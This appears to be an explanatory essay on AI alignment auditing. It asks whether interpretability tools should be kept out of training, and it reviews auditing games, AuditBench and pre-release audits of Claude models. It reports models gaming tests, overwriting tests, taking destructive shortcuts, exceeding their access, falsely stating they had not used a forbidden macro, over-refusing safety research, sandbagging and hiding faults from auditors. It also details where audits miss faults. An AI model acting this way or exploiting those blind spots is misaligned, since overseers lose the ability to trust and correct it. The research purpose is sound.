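*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts how often each checkpoint will show emergent misalignment and flags those with a predicted rate above 6%. The researchers chose this threshold on calibration data, using a score that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every dangerous checkpoint. A 5% threshold scored marginally better, but the 6% threshold missed fewer of the checkpoints that threshold defined as dangerous. A developer who worries more about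 missing a dangerous checkpoint than about wasting a run might use a different score.

If a developer picks the checkpoint with the best reading, that reading will overstate the checkpoint's quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally dishonest and should all score 0.30 on a deception probe, but each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest reading would average about 0.21, even though no checkpoint is better than the others. The developer can reduce this problem by setting a pass mark in advance, then checking the chosen model with a tool that wasn't used to choose it.

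*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows how a similar choice can go wrong when predicting misalignment from training data. Flexible forecasting methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on validation data from weaker models, compared with 0.92 for a simple logistic regression. On held-out stronger models, the simple method scored 0.79 and the flexible ones 0.74–0.77. The researchers had chosen the simple method by repeatedly testing how well each method predicted a model left out of its training data, and they fixed all their choices before running the final test.

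### Fixing the cause

A failed check can also help a developer find what went wrong in training. Suppose the reading from a reward-hacking probe starts to rise halfway through reinforcement learning. The developer stops the run, looks at the tasks the model has just begun to solve and finds that the model can overwrite their tests. The developer repairs those tasks and any others with the same flaw, then restarts from a checkpoint saved before the rise. Because training never rewards the model for a low reading, the repair itself gives the model no reason to disguise cheats that the probe can detect. Any cheats the probe misses will survive.

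Anthropic describes a repair of this kind in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company showed that certain stylistic features in prompts caused refusals, and traced the problem to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour. It corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests, so those requests could still serve as a fair test of the repair.

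Anthropic organises its repairs much as machine learning practitioners split their data. Audits and the monitoring of training and deployment serve as the test set, and the company does not develop repairs against them directly. When they reveal a problem, staff recreate it in a simple evaluation and use that to compare possible repairs. The training data for the repair come from a third source that differs from both. Developing repairs this way for blackmail by models acting as agents took several months. The company has not tried to repair some issues, including whistleblowing, because it has not studied their causes closely enough.

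It can be hard to tell whether new training fixes the cause of a behaviour or only penalises a symptom. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that provoked such behaviour and penalised it. Some of these tasks started at a point where the model appeared to have already misbehaved, and trained it to admit what had gone wrong. None of the new tasks rewarded the model for finishing the work, because such a reward could have encouraged it to misbehave covertly. Anthropic considers this a principled fix because it thinks the earlier training did not include such situations.

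Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, disagrees. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026), he says Anthropic managed to "superficially train away" strategic thinking towards unwanted actions, which he regards as a warning sign. Anthropic partly answers this by noting that the new tasks did not imitate the internal uses where the problems appeared, so any improvement there must come from generalisation. But the model could have generalised by learning better aims or by learning to hide bad ones more widely, and better behaviour alone would not show which had happened.

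Developers can also discard individual answers instead of whole models, but MacDermott's argument does not cover this if they then train on the answers they keep. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models with known faults wrote several answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model selected among them. The models then trained on the selected answers, which made the reward model's preferences part of training. Emergent misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, though by an average of only half a percentage point. Reward hacking fell in 65% of runs, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell in only 10%.

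*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the detected misbehaviour at several levels of generality and propose principles that rule it out, including its harder-to-detect forms. Developers would then train the model that failed the check on those principles. The post's author expects this to produce less hidden misbehaviour than a simple penalty would.

### Repeated audits as selection

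Even careful repairs can select for hidden faults if developers make enough of them. Suppose each new version of a training recipe has a 20% chance of introducing a fault. The check catches 90% of these faults, and the team removes them. The remaining faults, which appear in 2% of versions, carry over because each version builds on the last. After 20 versions, the chance of at least one hidden fault is

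1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

even though every version the team kept had passed the check. The same build-up over many rounds is why *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025) proposed training on a tool only once.

Researchers can also select for models that pass the check, even if they never put the tool's reading into a loss and don't know how the tool works. A team that sees which models pass will reuse their data and settings, and other teams will copy them. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may push models towards cheating that is harder to notice. Anthropic says that frequently adjusting against an evaluation could have an effect similar to training on it, especially when the adjustments have many degrees of freedom.

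MacDermott's argument assumes that practitioners draw training ideas at random, though he acknowledges that they do not. They use earlier scores to choose the next idea and usually try to push the score as high as possible. He still thinks this involves much more random trial than gradient descent does, and that overfitting is a far smaller problem in practice. Evidence from machine learning competitions supports him on ordinary tasks. It is less informative about audits for deception, where every round could miss the same problem.

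### Safeguards for a reserved check

A developer who wants a check to stay useful first has to keep it out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* credits the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with the best statement of this rule, which also forbids training on anything remotely similar to the check. A developer could extend Goodfire's split between training tools and release tests by keeping a third tool only to confirm important repairs.

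Developers should also limit the number of audits and log every one, including failures, informal trials and checks on abandoned models. Without the log, an outsider cannot tell whether a model passed the first time or after two failures. In the shared-recipe example, the chance that the model was misaligned was 2.6% in the first case and 90% in the second. The limit also needs a consequence, such as requiring the developer to change the recipe and bring in a fresh tool after two failures before trying again.

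Separating auditors from trainers further slows the leak of information about the tool. An auditor who reports only a pass or fail reveals little, but trainers then struggle to find the cause of a failure. A reasonable compromise is for auditors to describe the bad behaviour and give examples, but withhold the probe's weights, scores and test prompts. The trainers can then build their own evaluation, as Anthropic does.

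Companies have begun to involve reviewers from outside the team responsible for a model. Anthropic had a separate internal team and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage. It published both reviews, although the team that wrote the report did not accept every criticism. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an eight-week investigation after a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet. Such reviewers could also run a reserved check and keep its log, although neither arrangement involved keeping an audit tool secret from trainers.

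These rules work only if the training system follows them. An accidental leak affected 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have looked for it by inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received, with about a 0.02% chance of missing it. The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of finding a leak that affected 0.01% of episodes, so Redwood suggests automated tests and extra attention to the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

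A reserved tool can also lose accuracy without any leak. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty from a probe, taught models to treat cheating on a coding task as acceptable. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, but a new probe fitted to examples from that task detected the cheating perfectly. So if a repaired model passes a check it previously failed, the developer should test the tool on fresh examples of the fault before accepting the result.

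## Whether the independent check is reliable enough to rely on

A developer who keeps a transparency tool out of training gives up any benefit training on it might bring. This makes sense only if the tool later finds problems that other tests miss. Researchers can't measure that on an ordinary frontier model because nobody has a list of its faults to compare with the audit's findings, so they test the tool on models in which they have planted faults.

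### The auditing game

In 2019, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI was already testing interpretability tools with an auditing game. One researcher altered a neural network, for example, so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher received only the altered network and had to work out exactly what had changed. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the second researcher could use interpretability tools but could not look at the network's mistakes. This rule suits an audit for deception because a deceptive model would avoid making revealing mistakes in front of its auditors. Olah hoped that methods that reliably identified such changes would also catch real alignment faults.

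Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) applied the game to a language model with a secret motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted the motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The model's motive was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. To win, an auditor had to identify that motive, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

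*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played the auditing game found the model's hidden objective. Four attempts are too few to show reliably how often such an audit succeeds, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of its games. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, roughly the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

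Anthropic found that interpretability and the data search were both key to winning, but the two may have served much the same purpose. Agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but not with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder worked as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents. A real model's fault might not come from any particular documents.

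Their alternative, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives a list of activations h and writes a short text z about it. The other reads only z and tries to reconstruct h. Training both copies lowers

average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A text that captures more of what is in h allows a better reconstruction, so the descriptions should become more informative even though nobody has labelled the activations. The trained autoencoders captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

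In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using this tool found the hidden motive in 12–15% of games without seeing any training data. Auditors without it did so less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. So reading the model's internals added something that conversation alone did not. It helped that the researchers built the tool from copies of the misaligned model, whose weights had already learned from the Oxford documents. An auditor could do the same with a production model. But even with this help, the auditors failed in at least 85% of games.

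### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench covers a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by also penalising the original confessions. The combinations produced 56 models.

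The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, such as raw text without the usual chat format, and none of them reads the target's internals.

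Tools that read or alter activations helped only on the easiest models:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a tool that uses internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

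One poor tool lowers these averages. It steered the target towards honesty, which often made the target admit to faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them. Other tools gave good clues that the auditor failed to use. For a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. A more capable auditor might do better with the same clues.

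In AuditBench, the tools that use internals stopped helping on the models trained with penalties, even though that training acted only on what the models wrote. This is worrying for anyone who plans to keep internals as a check. The activations may have become harder to read, or the auditor may have found it harder to confirm a clue in conversation. AuditBench does not separate the two explanations.

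Its results don't show that text is always enough, either. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations.

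Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor has to guess every time, so the benchmark does not measure the rate of false alarms. A real audit has to be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. Anthropic included harmless models in a blind test of a lighter version of its own pre-release audit. A person working with an AI agent had to identify which three of five models deleted data or broke code when used inside the company. Someone who knew there were three and guessed at random would be right one time in ten. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so even a perfect score would show only that the audit works in basic cases.

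### What audits before release have found

In 2025, Anthropic carried out what it calls an alignment audit of Claude Opus 4, covering flattery, hidden goals and similar traits. One of its AI auditors used interpretability tools, but a different one made the best-known finding, that the model tended to drift into a state the company named "spiritual bliss". That auditor held hundreds of conversations in parallel.

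The 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview relied more on the models' internals. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

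In another case, researchers set up a tool to give Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might look like deception. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They also found the precomputed answer using a second interpretability method.

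In one training transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro although the instructions forbade it, and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, but its written reasoning did not.

The auditors also looked for signs that the models recognised tests. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

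To get these figures, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the transcript if any description showed awareness of a test. This rule could exaggerate a small error. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would count about 22% of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations makes it unlikely that such errors explain the figures. The researchers also rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed level in every case. They use the measure to compare tests, not as the probability that Claude believes it is in one.

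Anthropic's announcement does not link any of these findings to a decision to release or withhold a model. They mainly helped explain odd behaviour and show how far to trust other tests. If a model behaves well while it suspects it is being tested, that is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. This can affect a release decision indirectly, but Olah had a larger role in mind, in which an audit could reject a model outright.

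### What a clean result can miss

The worked examples in the previous section used a hypothetical check that catches 90% of misaligned models. AuditBench's best tool averaged 58%. If one model in five is misaligned and the audit raises no false alarms, that rate would leave about 9.5% of the accepted models misaligned. An audit that catches only 13%, as the single agent did in the hidden-motive game, would leave about 18%. A developer learns almost nothing when a model passes this weaker audit, and may be less careful afterwards if they treat the pass as proof of safety.

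One reason audits miss problems is that each tool covers only part of a model. In the hidden-motive game, when a natural language autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, its output mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. Output from autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor who tried only the later layer could have concluded that there was no hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may hold some information that it cannot express in words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. Their tool might miss such information even at the right layer.

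The computation required also limits how much an auditor can read. The tool writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so reading a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens. Suppose a 5,000-token response contains ten tokens where the activations reveal a plan. An auditor who reads 50 tokens at random has less than a 10% chance of reading any of them. A similar problem arose in a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer. The tool detected less awareness of being tested than Claude openly expressed, because Claude's remarks about the test took up a small part of each long response.

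A model can also evade a check that was never part of its training. Hubinger's example was a model that expected inspection and so rarely thought about deception. The evidence of unspoken test awareness shows that models sometimes meet one of the conditions for this, though not that any model has done it. More realistic tests would help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of test realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of cheating did not change significantly. The transcripts could still usually be distinguished from real ones.

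Auditing only at the end of training also means finding faults when they are hardest to repair. The language switching was easier to fix because it appeared in early versions of Opus 4.6, while the developers could still correct the data. The same tool takes too much compute to run on every token throughout reinforcement learning, so developers who want to catch problems early have to choose which checkpoints and transcripts to examine.

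### Reading individual neurons

In February 2026, before Anthropic published these results, Nanda doubted that audits of a model's internals were reliable enough yet to justify keeping them out of training. A more hopeful claim about the tools' foundations came in the autumn. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, because many seemed to serve several unrelated functions. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

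In October, Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier worked with Olah, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata believes that most neurons start with one function and develop related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these positive or negative sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

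The essay is explicitly a working hypothesis, and the reaction was mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing what the network does with it.

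More systematic work supports part of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that explaining a model's workings takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For instance, one neuron added the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

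Larger models may still be harder to audit this way. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. In the model it studied, the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts were enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor of the largest model would therefore have far more to read at every token.

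Readable neurons would remove one source of error, since an auditor would no longer depend on a second network that might leave things out or make them up. But to show that nothing dangerous is present, an auditor needs almost complete coverage. If a model has a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative job, failing to explain 2–4% of the jobs leaves 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. If harmful goals are spread out in the same way, an auditor could understand every neuron involved and still miss the goal.

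*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Lindsey's December update shows that Anthropic's need for interpretability has also grown since Nanda wrote, but needing the tools more does not make them more accurate.

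### Errors that training has not selected for

Defenders of an independent check can accept most of these limits, because a tool that often misses problems can still provide evidence. Suppose an audit catches 13% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Let c be the first rate and f the second. By Bayes' rule, the audit multiplies the odds that a model is good by

(1 − f) / (1 − c) = 0.99 / 0.87 ≈ 1.14 after a clean result

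f / c = 0.01 / 0.13 ≈ 0.08 after an alarm.

If the odds that a model is aligned were 4:1 before the audit, a clean result raises them only to about 4.6:1. An alarm raises the chance that the model is misaligned from 20% to about 76%. A weak audit can therefore give a strong warning even though a clean result gives little reassurance. Training on the tool until every model passes would remove both the warning and the reassurance.

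The strength of the warning depends on the 1% false-alarm rate, which AuditBench does not measure. Natural language autoencoders often make false statements about the text in front of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They try to confirm important findings by other methods, and in one case searched the training data for mistranslated examples. Each confirmation makes it less likely that the alarm is false.

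The argument also requires that nothing else has selected for the tool's mistakes. A model that plans for inspection could do so, and so could a developer who keeps revising the training until the audit passes. Natural language autoencoders are currently somewhat protected from direct training because they take too much compute to run throughout reinforcement learning. Neurons lack that protection, because a model computes their activations anyway and a developer could add them to the loss with little extra compute.

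Shone and Dunlap give an example of what a reading outside the training target can reveal. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and judge them largely by whether the model can still answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and readings from the models' neurons helped to show how. The unlearning had lowered the models' test scores, but it had never rewarded the models for giving misleading readings from these neurons, which Shone and Dunlap chose later.
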